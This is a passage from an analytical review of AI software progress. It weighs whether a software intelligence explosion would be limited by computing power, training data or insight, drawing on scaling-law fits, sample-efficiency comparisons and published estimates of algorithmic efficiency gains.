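In the toy model, the company gains nothing when software quality rises from 100 to 1,000 on fixed compute, because capability has already reached its limit of T². When training compute then rises tenfold, capability rises a hundredfold, although nobody has invented anything new. A forecaster who measured software by dividing capability by compute would see a tenfold improvement and credit it to researchers. Past software progress would then be a bad guide to what AI researchers could achieve on a fixed stock of chips.

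The toy model is deliberately extreme, since real innovations seldom do nothing below a certain scale. But milder scale dependence would also make discovery harder. Josephson writes in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the algorithmic improvements that help most at scale take the most compute to find and validate. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* adds that a new method may barely beat a carefully tuned old one at a small scale, so recognising its promise takes good judgement. At a large scale, the difference can be too big to miss. If nobody had discovered the Transformer before 2026, even a badly built one would have beaten the older design it replaced, perhaps by a factor of 100, compared with 1,000 for a good one.

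In reply to their own toy model, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because the companies were scaling up. They expected to have more compute each year, so they looked for methods that would use it, and they could test those methods as the chips arrived. If their compute were frozen for a long time, they might look for methods that get more out of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. AI systems told to improve themselves on fixed chips would have the same incentive.

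Ho suspects that such methods are hard to find, since otherwise someone would have found them already. This is only weak evidence, because the companies with the most money and staff have had little reason to look. Past scale dependence may also be an unreliable guide in the other direction. Forethought suggests that each increase in training compute may make new ideas available, and nobody knows how many useful ones the next increase will bring. If AI took over research only after training runs had grown from 10^27 to 10^32 FLOP, it might find many improvements that were previously out of reach, even if the supply of chips then stopped growing.

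Ho leans towards thinking that compute bottlenecks are strong, while Davidson leans towards thinking they are weak until late in an intelligence explosion, but their estimates are close. Davidson gives a 10% to 40% chance that effective compute could grow 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. Ho puts the chance of software progress on that scale at about 15%.

The main constraint may also be shifting from computing power to data. *GPT-4.5* quotes a conversation in which one of the model's developers said that research up to GPT-4 had largely been short of compute, but that from GPT-4.5 onwards it was in some respects "much more data bound".

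## The view that data and practice set the pace

Language models are much better at programming than at accounting or law. Will Depue, an AI researcher, argues in *A Stargate for Data* (2026) that this gap comes from the supply of training examples. Programmers have put vast amounts of code online, along with problems that a computer can grade, while accountants and lawyers keep most of their work private. Depue thinks that with equally good data, models would already be as good at accounting, legal advice and many medical tasks as they are at writing software.

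If this view is right, AI improves in one field after another as companies gather data on each. The time it takes to automate the economy then depends mostly on how fast they can gather that data. Better algorithms and more chips help much less, because they can't supply facts that nobody has written down about the work.

Free data is also running short. Depue estimates that there are about 300 trillion tokens of useful public text (a token is a word or part of one). AI companies already pay outside suppliers roughly $7 billion a year for more data, and he expects that figure to pass $100 billion by 2030.

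### The sample-efficiency gap

Sample efficiency is how little data a learner needs to become competent at a task, and people need far less than AI does. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compared the two in *The data black hole at the center of AI* in June 2026. A person who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in roughly 200 million tokens by adulthood, while developers train frontier models on tens to hundreds of trillions. Patel calls the difference close to a millionfold, but that is true only of the largest training runs. For a model trained on ten trillion tokens, the difference is 50,000-fold.

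Models still need a lot of data after pre-training. Reinforcement learning works only if the model sometimes gets a task right, because otherwise there is no success to reward. Companies therefore pay experts to write worked examples and marking schemes, and have the model attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times. According to Patel, every skill takes at least hundreds of experts, even turning old documents into tidy Word files. By contrast, an educated person can learn a new programming language without a hundred teachers.

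Such training can still be profitable, because a company can sell a common skill across billions of sessions. It is less profitable for tasks that differ between workplaces. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel describes a biologist whose job included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that a model could easily learn this. Patel replies that each laboratory prepares its slides in its own way, so someone would have to build a new training process for every laboratory and every small task, whereas a new employee needs only a few corrections.

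Patel also infers that data has driven most recent progress. Models with freely available parameters trail the best commercial ones by only about four months. He thinks rivals catch up so quickly because they can train on a leading model's answers, which don't reveal the methods behind it. This is weak evidence, because six months earlier he had suggested that rivals kept up through poached staff, rumours or reverse engineering, all of which can spread methods as well as data.

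### Whether the comparison with people is fair

Part of the gap comes from comparing an experienced learner with an untrained one. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, but has already spent 16 years learning how objects move and how people behave. An untrained network has none of this knowledge. A 2018 experiment by Rachit Dubey and colleagues showed how much such knowledge can help. People finished a simple platform game in under two minutes, but needed more than 20 for a version redrawn so that ladders, keys and monsters were no longer recognizable. Patel replies that even if all 16 years count as driving practice, Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data.

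Evolution may have done some of the learning too. Patel answers that the human genome holds about three gigabytes, while the parameters of a frontier model take up terabytes. At two bits per letter, the genome actually holds less than one gigabyte, which strengthens his argument. A genome that small can't contain a trained network, but it could contain a good learning rule and a set of drives that direct attention to useful things. Researchers might be able to find a rule that compact, which should encourage anyone hoping to close the gap.

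Children also learn from sights and sounds. Patel estimates that counting those raises their data to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, which cuts the gap to between a hundredfold and ten-thousandfold. He points out that blind and deaf people take in much less sensory data and are just as intelligent. That is a good argument against explaining human intelligence by the volume of sensory data, though blind and deaf people still learn from touch and movement.

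A further possibility is that the brain learns from less because it is bigger. It has about 100 trillion connections, against perhaps 5 trillion parameters in a frontier model, and larger models do need less data. Patel tests this with the "Chinchilla" scaling law, which DeepMind researchers fitted to language models in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's prediction error, N its number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is error that no model can remove, and the other letters are constants, with α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. If a developer divides compute between N and D to minimize L, the parameter term is β/α, or 0.82, times the data term. An infinitely large model would have no parameter term, so its data term could be 1.82 times as large for the same total error. D could then shrink by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5. Size therefore explains a difference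 in data of roughly one order of magnitude at most, if a formula fitted to ordinary models still holds at this extreme.

The fairest comparison is between an educated adult and a fully trained model, each learning something new. Models do this best through in-context learning, where they pick up a task from examples or instructions in the prompt without any change to their parameters. For example, a model can often use an unfamiliar programming tool after reading its manual once. But in-context learning is less flexible than human learning and doesn't last as long, and companies probably wouldn't spend billions on expert examples if a prompt could replace them. The millionfold figure overstates the gap between trained models and people in learning new tasks, but the gap is still large.

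### Quantity, quality and coverage

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) separates three shortages that people often lump together:

| Shortage | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | More data of a kind the company already has | More encyclopedia articles, or more programming exercises of the same difficulty |
| Quality | Better demonstrations of skills the data already shows | Step-by-step expert solutions to hard mathematics problems |
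| Coverage | Knowledge and skills absent from the data | How to operate the machines in a particular factory |

The quantity of data is the easiest to stretch. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites a finding that models learn almost as much from up to four passes over the same text as from the same amount of fresh text, after which the gains fall off quickly. Four passes would make Depue's 300 trillion tokens equivalent to about 1,200 trillion.

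Spending more can improve data quality, but only up to a point. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds reinforcement learning environments, says in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* that the supply of experts limits how fast the company can work. For example, training a model to resist malicious instructions takes people who are very good at attacking models, and few are available to hire.

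Coverage is the hardest to fix, and it is central to the best-known argument that AI can't become superintelligent inside a data centre.

### Work that leaves no record

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that getting good at most things takes practice, and that AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise. Text about a task is seldom a record of someone doing it. Code is an exception, because the text is the finished work. For most other jobs, Reed compares language models to a chess program trained on commentary instead of games. The models write persuasive strategy advice for the card game Dominion, but that doesn't make them good at playing it.

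Reed says better sample efficiency can't solve this, because even an efficient learner learns nothing without data. He also doubts that AI researchers could simulate the missing practice. To build a useful simulation of running a company, they would already have to know which decisions succeed. Some of that information doesn't exist until customers choose, so no simulator could produce it in advance.

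Reed's title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it. An isolated AI that improves itself against tests may raise its scores without getting better at the real task. Reed's evidence comes from SWE-bench, a test in which models fix bugs in real software. The software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. If scores are this misleading in programming, where work is easy to check, they should be more misleading in politics or business.

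He concludes that companies will have to put AI to work throughout the economy before it can become superintelligent at most things, so wider use would contribute to progress as well as result from it.

The way people learn on the job weakens Reed's argument. A new manager also has no archive of past negotiations to study, yet becomes competent after a modest number of attempts. Missing records are a lasting obstacle only if AI needs far more attempts than a person does, so Reed's argument still depends on sample efficiency.

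### Networks, learning algorithms and what carries over

In its reply, Forethought agrees that trained networks transfer badly from one field to another, but argues that the algorithms that train them transfer well. A network trained on chess is useless at Go, but DeepMind's AlphaZero algorithm mastered both games by playing against itself. Engineers designed the Transformer for text, and it also works for images, sound and robot control. Human learning evolved for life on the savannah, but people can also use it to study string theory.

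AI that had automated AI research could design a very sample-efficient learner inside a data centre and train it on other work afterwards. To find a learning method that carries over to other work, it could develop candidates on programming and mathematics, then test them on video games, accounting software and badly designed government systems. A method that worked on all of those would probably work in an office too. The author lists other ways to need less real data, including better in-context learning and AI-written training data, but is unsure whether training from scratch will ever match human sample efficiency.

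These examples don't fully support the argument, because an algorithm can work in a new field and still be very inefficient there. AlphaZero could learn both games, but it needed millions of practice games for each and a simulator with exactly the right rules.

DiscoRL, a project that uses computers rather than people to find learning rules, offers a more direct test. Google DeepMind ran the search on 57 Atari games, then used the resulting rule, unchanged, to train agents on sets of games not used in the search. The rule was competitive with or better than the best human-designed rules. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a reader's summary of the research, reports that a search across 103 more varied environments produced a stronger rule, called Disco103.

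Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, later tested Disco103 on tasks less like those it was developed on, in which two agents learn to cooperate. In short navigation runs, the team's score rose by 1.07 points, but the agent trained with Disco103 became slightly worse when paired with the untrained version of its partner. With eight times as much training, Disco103 overtook a human-designed method. In a cooking game with unfamiliar partners, it scored 9.96, compared with 2.99 for that method.

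Within games and simulations, this supports Forethought's claim that learning algorithms carry over. It also supports Reed's objection that researchers can't judge a learning algorithm without a varied set of real problems, since more variety gave a better rule. *GREMLIN* (2026) describes an attempt to replace those human-designed games with 16 worlds generated by random neural networks, but its results don't settle whether a rule found this way can compete.

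### Progress towards a more efficient learner

Researchers have made models more sample-efficient, but not nearly enough to close the gap. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) matched a standard recipe with about a fifth of the data, mainly by penalising large parameters much more heavily and averaging the predictions of several models. *q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) reached about 12.9 times the data efficiency of its reference recipe on 100 million tokens. Even if that gain held at the largest scale, it would only shrink a 100,000-fold gap to nearly 8,000-fold.

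Mandal and colleagues made 960 passes over the same text to get this result, so they reduced the need for data by using more computing power. A company could spare that computing power while its supply of chips was growing, but in a software intelligence explosion every extra pass would take computing power away from experiments.

Patel thinks automated AI researchers may not be able to do much better. In his 2025 essay, he found it "super implausible" that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn could work out how to build a system that has it. But a researcher may not need that ability to build such a system, since human engineers design machines that do things no human can.

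AI systems have also begun to make small improvements of this kind. Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Research Arena*, gave AI agents a small language-model training program and up to 100 experiments of ten minutes each. The best agent cut the number of tokens needed, counting repeats, from 399 million to 152 million for roughly the same quality. An automatic search that could only adjust preset options reached 388 million. In September 2026, an autonomous research system led the public ranking in the ten-million-word track of BabyLM, a contest in training models on little text. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, give its score as 42.25, against 41.80 for the best outside entry. The leading models in that track still scored close to chance on everyday physical reasoning.

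### Why data shortages might slow an explosion without stopping it

If only a software intelligence explosion can produce a much better learner, a lack of data might prevent both. The Forethought paper argues that the quantity of data is no obstacle, because software progress reduces the amount needed and researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment. It accepts that insufficient data quality and coverage would slow the explosion.

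The concession about quality concerns the "human-quality ceiling". Companies have improved their data by filtering out bad text, hiring experts and building exercises from human-written software. These methods all rely on existing human skill. Once AI is better than the best experts, it must create better examples itself, perhaps by thinking about a problem for a long time and training its successor on the answer. This is harder, but possible wherever checking an answer is easier than finding it, and people already write exercises that they can mark but couldn't solve.

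Coverage would suffer because an explosion would make human writing about AI out of date. Today's models learned about the Transformer from millions of tutorials, discussions and programs, not just from the paper that introduced it. If AI invents a replacement, no such library will exist, and a few papers written by AI won't be enough for a model that needs thousands of examples. AI could then fall behind human researchers on the methods it invented, even if it matched them on older ones. The author calls the extra work needed to close this gap a "paradigm tax". Companies could do this work by having AI write a new library or by making their models learn from fewer examples.

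The author expects both problems to lengthen every step by about the same proportion. In Forethought's example, an explosion would otherwise take four months to go from human-level to somewhat superhuman AI, and one more month to reach superintelligence. If every step takes 50% longer, these steps last six months and six weeks, so progress is slower but still accelerates. The author would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the explosion's length.

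This argument depends on the delay staying in proportion. Superhuman examples may get harder to produce at each step, especially in work where answers are hard to check. In Davidson and Houlden's median case, each doubling is at first only about 3% quicker than the last, so a data problem that made each doubling 4% slower relative to the last would end the acceleration. The author considers one model in which difficulty rises gradually, but only until data reaches the human ceiling. In that model, the rising difficulty would have slowed past progress, and later acceleration would be stronger than forecasters expect.

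A reader of the report raised a more basic doubt. Good researchers need taste, meaning a sense of which ideas are worth testing, and in a fast-moving field they must keep renewing it from little evidence. An explosion might therefore be unable to start until AI has human-level sample efficiency. The report answers that people would keep doing the parts of research for which data is scarce, and that without them AI could get by through constant testing and sheer numbers. Relying on people is plausible for a while, but they would become a bottleneck as AI sped up everything else. The report also accepts that missing data could significantly delay the automation of AI research if skills learned in one exercise carry over poorly to others.

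### Collecting the data afterwards

Even a learner as efficient as a person would need some experience of each job. Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, AI would have about 300 years of experience to learn from. Reed doubts that this would go so smoothly, and told Transformer that even if everyone at the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, the first attempt to learn from months of recordings would fail. He said such setbacks could add several years.

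Companies may also refuse to share what they know. Forethought gives the example of three firms that supply the sandwich trade and each earn $1 a year. If all three sell their data to an AI company, the trade's profits rise to $9. If only two sell, profits rise to $5, but the third firm controls the only scarce input and takes $4. That leaves the two sellers with $1 between them, down from $2. Even if all three agree to sell for $3 each, any one of them could hold out and earn $4 instead.

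The author's preferred solution is an exclusive deal, in which a firm trains a model on its own data and nobody else can use the result. That protects the firm's advantage, but AI then learns each trade more slowly than it would from pooled data. The author still guesses that in competitive industries, AI would learn to do most work within a year of the explosion, because firms that refused such deals would lose business to those that accepted them.

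## How fast AI software has improved, and from what

Each of the three views implies a different pattern in the history of AI. If progress depends mainly on insight, there should be many separate inventions that each reduced the compute needed for training. If it depends mainly on computing power, much of the gain should appear only in large training runs. If it depends mainly on data, newer text should have improved models more than newer designs have. Researchers have begun to test these predictions, but so far they have mostly measured the total gain.

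### Estimates from published models

Hernandez and Brown estimated a 44-fold gain in image recognition from 15 rebuilt models and a single target, AlexNet's performance. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains how the choice of target affects such estimates. Better software seems to contribute little when the target is easy, because an old design can reach it with a little more compute. If the target is so hard that an old design might need an impossible amount of compute, software seems to account for nearly all the progress. Ho's *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* reports that moving the target can change the estimated halving time tenfold.

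In 2024, Anson Ho and others at Epoch AI published an estimate for language models that avoids choosing a target. They fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula to 231 models from 2012 to 2023:

L = E + A/(N·q_N)^α + B/(D·q_D)^β

As before, L is prediction error, N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training text. The new terms, q_N and q_D, measure how well developers use each parameter and each word. A q_D of 2 means that a given amount of text is as useful as twice that amount was in the reference year. The formula assumes that both terms grow by a fixed percentage every year. Under this assumption, the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold reduction per year, or about 22,000-fold over the whole period.

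Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objected that the formula treats every company's software as equally good in a given year. Some companies have better methods than others, and companies can decide how much data to use after seeing how good their methods are. Suppose one company can lead the market with a modest dataset because its methods are excellent, while a weaker rival needs far more data to keep up. Their models perform about equally, so the rival's extra data seems to have achieved little, and the statistical estimates understate the effect of data and overstate the effect of software. The error is reversed if the companies with the most data also have the best methods.

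The error could be large. In the formula, the rate of software progress is the yearly improvement at a fixed amount of data, divided by β, which measures how much extra data helps. Controlled experiments put β at around 0.37, but the 2024 analysis put it at about 0.04. If the experiments are right, the analysis used a β about nine times too small, and progress was nine times slower than it seemed. An estimated threefold improvement a year would become about 13%. Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate, because the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. He also ran simulations in which true progress was 45% a year. The standard method estimated 16.5% when better software tended to be used with more data, and 93% when it tended to be used with less.

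Companies differ greatly in how efficiently they use compute. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. The most efficient developer got about 61 times as much out of its compute as small developers. Even within one company, some models could be about 40 times as efficient as others. After allowing for differences between developers, they found that shared progress raised efficiency 7.5-fold in roughly a year and a half, or three- to fourfold a year. This makes a ninefold overstatement seem less likely, but it doesn't remove Whitfill's problem, since a company also chooses the compute for each of its models separately.

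Some much higher estimates measure something else. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, measures how quickly the compute needed to match an earlier model's performance falls. For each score on an index of ten benchmarks, the author drew a line through the models that had each set a new low for the compute needed to reach it. The compute fell 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold a year on a weighted average of the lines.

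Catching up is easier than leading, partly because a small model can be trained on the answers of an earlier, larger one, a method called distillation. A company trying to improve the world's best model on a fixed stock of chips has no better model to learn from. The slopes of the lines are also very uncertain, ranging from about twofold to nearly 30,000-fold a year. In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, one critic said that such a wide range showed the method was unreliable. Newer models are also more likely to have been trained for the benchmarks, and many reach high scores by using more computing while they answer. The critic still agreed that threefold a year was too low for catching up. The author forecast 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% range of 2 to 200.

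*The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that the price of running a model to reach a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year. To isolate software progress, the paper considers only open models, where competition keeps profit margins from distorting prices, and removes the effect of cheaper chips. The remaining decline was about threefold a year.

| What researchers measured | Period | Gain per year |
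|---|---|---|
| Compute to match AlexNet (Hernandez and Brown) | 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold |
| Compute to reach a given error in predicting text (Epoch AI's 2024 analysis) | 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold |
| Compute to reach a given MMLU-Pro score (Mertens and colleagues) | 2022–2025 | 3- to 4-fold |
| Cost of running open models, excluding cheaper chips (*The Price of Progress*) | up to 2025 | about 3-fold |
| Compute to catch up with an earlier model (MIRI) | 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold |

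Several of these figures are close to three, but their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. The same is true of the halving times of six to eight months quoted near the start. Steven Byrnes, who collected those halving times in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, argues that they describe three different things: Epoch AI's 2024 analysis; the cost of running models, which he thinks fell mainly through distillation; and a guess of about fourfold a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

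Byrnes suspects that Amodei counts some progress twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, and the added communication between them cuts the share of their capacity it can use from 60% to 40%. If its engineers then restore that share to 60%, the company may call this a 1.5-fold software gain, but anyone who has already counted the new chips at full value would be counting the gain again. In support, a commenter noted that large training runs used about 30% of their chips' capacity in 2019 and roughly 40% to 55% in later years, so years of engineering mostly kept utilisation from falling. Other commenters pointed out that Amodei was describing the current rate, which may be higher than the earlier one.

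Ho's best guess of tenfold a year comes from a review he wrote for Epoch AI in February 2026. The error ranges of the estimates he reviewed ran from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold. He still trusts the general conclusion that efficiency improves several-fold a year, partly because different methods agree on it. A comparison of two OpenAI models also supports it. The small open model gpt-oss-20b does much better than GPT-3 on a broad knowledge test with about the same training compute, which implies a gain of two- to fivefold a year. Ho's best guess is higher because it includes post-training, though companies publish too little about their post-training compute for anyone to work out a trend.

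Forecasts depend heavily on this uncertain rate. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) ran 200,000 simulations using a range of published estimates. A software intelligence explosion occurred in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress, and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens, more than knowing all the other inputs together. Policy documents also give different figures for this rate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives two- to sixfold a year, while *The Closing Window* (2026) quotes 3- to 60-fold in discussing how long regulators can rely on compute thresholds.

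### Retraining the old designs

Ho found his own tenfold figure puzzling. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model, came out almost six years apart. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, yet the two designs look fairly similar.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct the 22,000-fold gain from the gains of individual innovations. To let each innovation's compute-equivalent gain change with scale, they wrote it as a function f(C), where the old method needs C operations and the new one needs C/f(C).

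The team began with ablations, which remove one component at a time to measure its contribution. They put older versions of parts back into a small modern Transformer and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same error. Most of the newer parts had improved compute efficiency less than twofold, and changes to the learning-rate schedule, which controls the size of each training adjustment, had contributed almost nothing.

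The gains also overlapped. Multiplied together, with the switch to the Transformer included, they would give a 21.7-fold improvement over the LSTM, the previous standard design for language models, but the measured improvement was 7.9-fold. Including other researchers' estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token, brings the total to about 76-fold, nearly 300 times too small to explain the 22,000-fold gain.

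The team then trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes, from about 1.6 million to 20–30 million parameters. More compute reduced error for both designs, but more so for the Transformer. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending both trends to the compute used by a typical notable model in 2017 gives a gap of about 77-fold.

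They repeated the test with a Transformer that lacked four improvements made since 2017. It was less efficient than the modern version, but it improved with scale at almost the same rate. The four improvements therefore seem to help about as much in a large training run as in a small one.

The other change that depended on scale was a correction to how developers divide compute between parameters and training text. Kaplan scaling, influential advice from 2020, led developers to put too much compute into parameters. The Chinchilla research of 2022 showed that they should increase both in equal proportion. The mistake reduced efficiency only a little in small runs but more in large ones.

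Gundlach and colleagues extended all these trends to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023:

| Change | Gain at 2023 scale | Share of the total, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All changes that don't depend on scale | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Together | about 3,360-fold | 100% |

Because the gains multiply, it is natural to divide the credit logarithmically. Measured this way, the two changes that depend on scale account for 88% of the total gain. That total corresponds to about 2.1-fold a year. (Some commentary, including Ho's review, quotes larger totals from an earlier version of the paper.) At 10^16 FLOP, by contrast, all the software progress over the period might amount to only 20-fold. Moore's law, the trend of chips doubling in power about every two years, would have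 given a 32-fold gain in ten years.

A 6.5-fold gap remains between this total and the 22,000-fold estimate. Better data, many small untested innovations or an error in the trends could explain it. The trends are the weakest part of the work, because the LSTM runs all used less than 10^17 FLOP and the 352-fold figure extrapolates from them by more than five orders of magnitude. Few researchers have studied how to train large LSTMs, and better settings might narrow the difference between the trends. The team reports that the two changes still account for most of the gain if that difference is 25% larger or smaller. This check covers modest errors, but it can't rule out a trend that bends at larger scales.

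A commenter on Byrnes's article objected that the team had tested only six innovations, while the field had produced more than forty, including a new optimizer that alone gave about a twofold improvement. A team member replied that the team was trying to explain an estimate of progress up to 2023, and that many of the listed innovations came later. This answers the objection for the older estimate, but it also means the experiments are a poor guide to progress since then.

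### How the baseline changes the rate

If an innovation's value depends on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on what researchers compare new models with. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of mixture-of-experts models that have the same design but use more compute each year. The models' efficiency improves by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but not at all relative to ordinary Transformers, which use their whole network for every token.

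To see how both can be true, suppose an LSTM would need 100 times as much compute as the first model in the series to match it:

| Year | Compute an LSTM would need, relative to the model | Compute an ordinary Transformer would need, relative to the model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 2 |
| 1 | 163 | 2 |
| 2 | 266 | 2 |
| 3 | 433 | 2 |

Nobody invents anything between year 0 and year 3. The models' lead over the LSTM grows only because each model is larger than the last and the Transformer's advantage increases with size. If the developer stopped adding compute after year 3, the LSTM column would stay at 433. A forecaster who read the 63% as a rate of invention would expect the growth to continue. The toy model by Cunningham and colleagues gives an extreme example of this error.

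Byrnes thinks that Epoch AI's 2024 estimate is largely an effect of this kind. He estimates that, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, improvements to the core learning algorithm have produced a less than tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30% a year. A commenter doubted this explanation because Epoch AI's data includes models of different sizes from the same years. If later models were no better than earlier ones trained with the same compute, this should in principle be visible in the statistics. In practice, the models with the most compute are mostly recent, which makes the effects of time and compute hard to separate. Settling the dispute will probably require experiments, which Whitfill also recommends for his own problem.

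### Better data or better algorithms

"Algorithmic progress" usually means any improvement that extra compute doesn't explain, so it includes better training data. Ho credits the researcher Beren Millidge with the best argument that data accounts for most of this progress. Developers used to train models on lightly filtered web text. They now filter it heavily, pay experts to write new text, and have AI generate examples of the tasks they want a model to do. Surge AI, a supplier of such data, had more than $1 billion in revenue by mid-2025.

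Ho gives DistilBERT as an example of what data can do. This small model learned from a larger one called BERT, and it kept 97% of BERT's ability with 3% as much training compute. Another example is Microsoft's Phi models, which learned largely from AI-written text. They may help explain why Microsoft was the most efficient developer in the comparison by Mertens and colleagues. But Ho notes that some studies tried to leave out models trained this way and still found very fast progress, so data doesn't fully solve his puzzle.

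An experiment published in September 2026 directly compared the effects of better data and better model design. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the researchers took one public collection of text and one published recipe for building a model, which covered its design and training settings. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The researchers trained models on combinations of old and new recipes and text, using up to 10^19 FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. Better text cut the compute needed for a given score 12.0-fold, and better recipes cut it 3.7-fold.

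That is about 1.5-fold a year for data and 1.24-fold a year for recipes. Together, the newest recipe and newest text gave 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, whereas multiplying the separate gains gives 44-fold. As in the ablations, combining improvements measured one at a time overstates their joint effect.

The experiment probably overstates the importance of data for the largest models. Frontier models use millions of times more compute than the models in the experiment. A small model has little capacity, so poor text crowds out good text, whereas a very large model can absorb mediocre text and still learn from the rest. Strict filtering may even hurt a large model, because it leaves so little text that the developer has to repeat it many times.

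Better recipes also have benefits that a small test can't measure. Many of them prevent large training runs from breaking down or running out of memory. Without them, a company couldn't use its extra chips at all, but in a small run they save almost nothing. Most of the newer text collections are better selections from the same crawl of the web, so progress from better selection will run out unless companies keep finding or creating new material.

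Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* examines the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a set error as quickly as possible. Data can't explain the gains because all the programmers use the same text. With model size also fixed, efficiency improved by about 1.6-fold a year. That is faster than the 1.24-fold from recipes in the September experiment, perhaps because the contestants were tuning everything for one small model.

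Byrnes checked his account against nanochat, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that trains a model as good as GPT-2 for $73. OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2 in 2019, so the cost fell about 600-fold in seven years. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware contributed 6-fold, better data 8-fold, better learning algorithms 5-fold, and a closer fit between program and chips 2.5-fold. Excluding hardware, the gain is 100-fold, or a little under twofold a year. The breakdown is a guess, and Byrnes says he has no experience of training language models. The example still shows that costs can fall dramatically without a long series of major inventions.

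Data and algorithms can also be impossible to separate. As a commenter on his article pointed out, AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, produced all its own training data by playing against itself. This new data existed only because of the algorithm. Similarly, the practice tasks used for reinforcement learning on programming and mathematics would have been of little use before developers knew how to train a language model on them.

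### Whether thinking or testing produced the gains

These measurements don't directly show how researchers made their discoveries. A commenter on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argued that people misread efficiency figures as a measure of cleverness. Without cheaper computing, the commenter argued, researchers couldn't have afforded the trial and error behind many of their inventions, though their papers make the process look more orderly. Growth in compute may therefore account for a good deal of a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency, even though researchers try to subtract its effect.

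The Transformer and the Chinchilla correction dominate the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues. The Transformer was a new design, which is evidence that insight matters, although most of its measured value came from later increases in scale. The Chinchilla correction needed few new ideas, but researchers had to train many models of different sizes. Byrnes suggests that it came late because those runs were expensive and the mistake had mattered little until models became large. Two cases can't establish a general rule, but they fit poorly with the view that progress comes steadily from many clever ideas.

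Progress in data looks more like testing. Researchers can filter a collection of text in a new way, train a small model on it and see whether its scores improve. Automated researchers could run many such tests without unusual insight. This would help a software intelligence explosion if results from small models reliably held for large ones. But if large models need different text from small ones, as the September experimenters suspect, researchers would still need a lot of compute to test on large models.

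Studies of the best models attribute a large role to compute, but the size of that role depends on the method. Mertens and colleagues credit compute with 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines scores from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of ability. From its results, Tadepalli calculates that software contributed slightly more than half of the yearly improvement. The higher figure for compute depends heavily on GPT-4.5, which was the best model in the last period Mertens and colleagues studied and was unusually inefficient for an OpenAI model. Both estimates concern what made models better, not how much compute researchers needed to discover the software improvements.

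The largest gap in the record is post-training, which neither the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues nor the one from September 2026 covers. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists an August 2025 finding that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were as big an improvement as the Transformer on some benchmarks. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate from the same research that this change improved models about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, but made them much more expensive to run.

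Reasoning models also complicate the argument that software progress depends on scale. Ho observes that AI improved in the year before his review even though training compute grew little. He thinks better data explains this more easily than innovations that need scale. Much of that data consisted of practice tasks for reinforcement learning. Nobody outside the companies knows how many failed experiments it took to make that training work, or how large those experiments had to be.

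## Whether more research labour can make up for limited computing power

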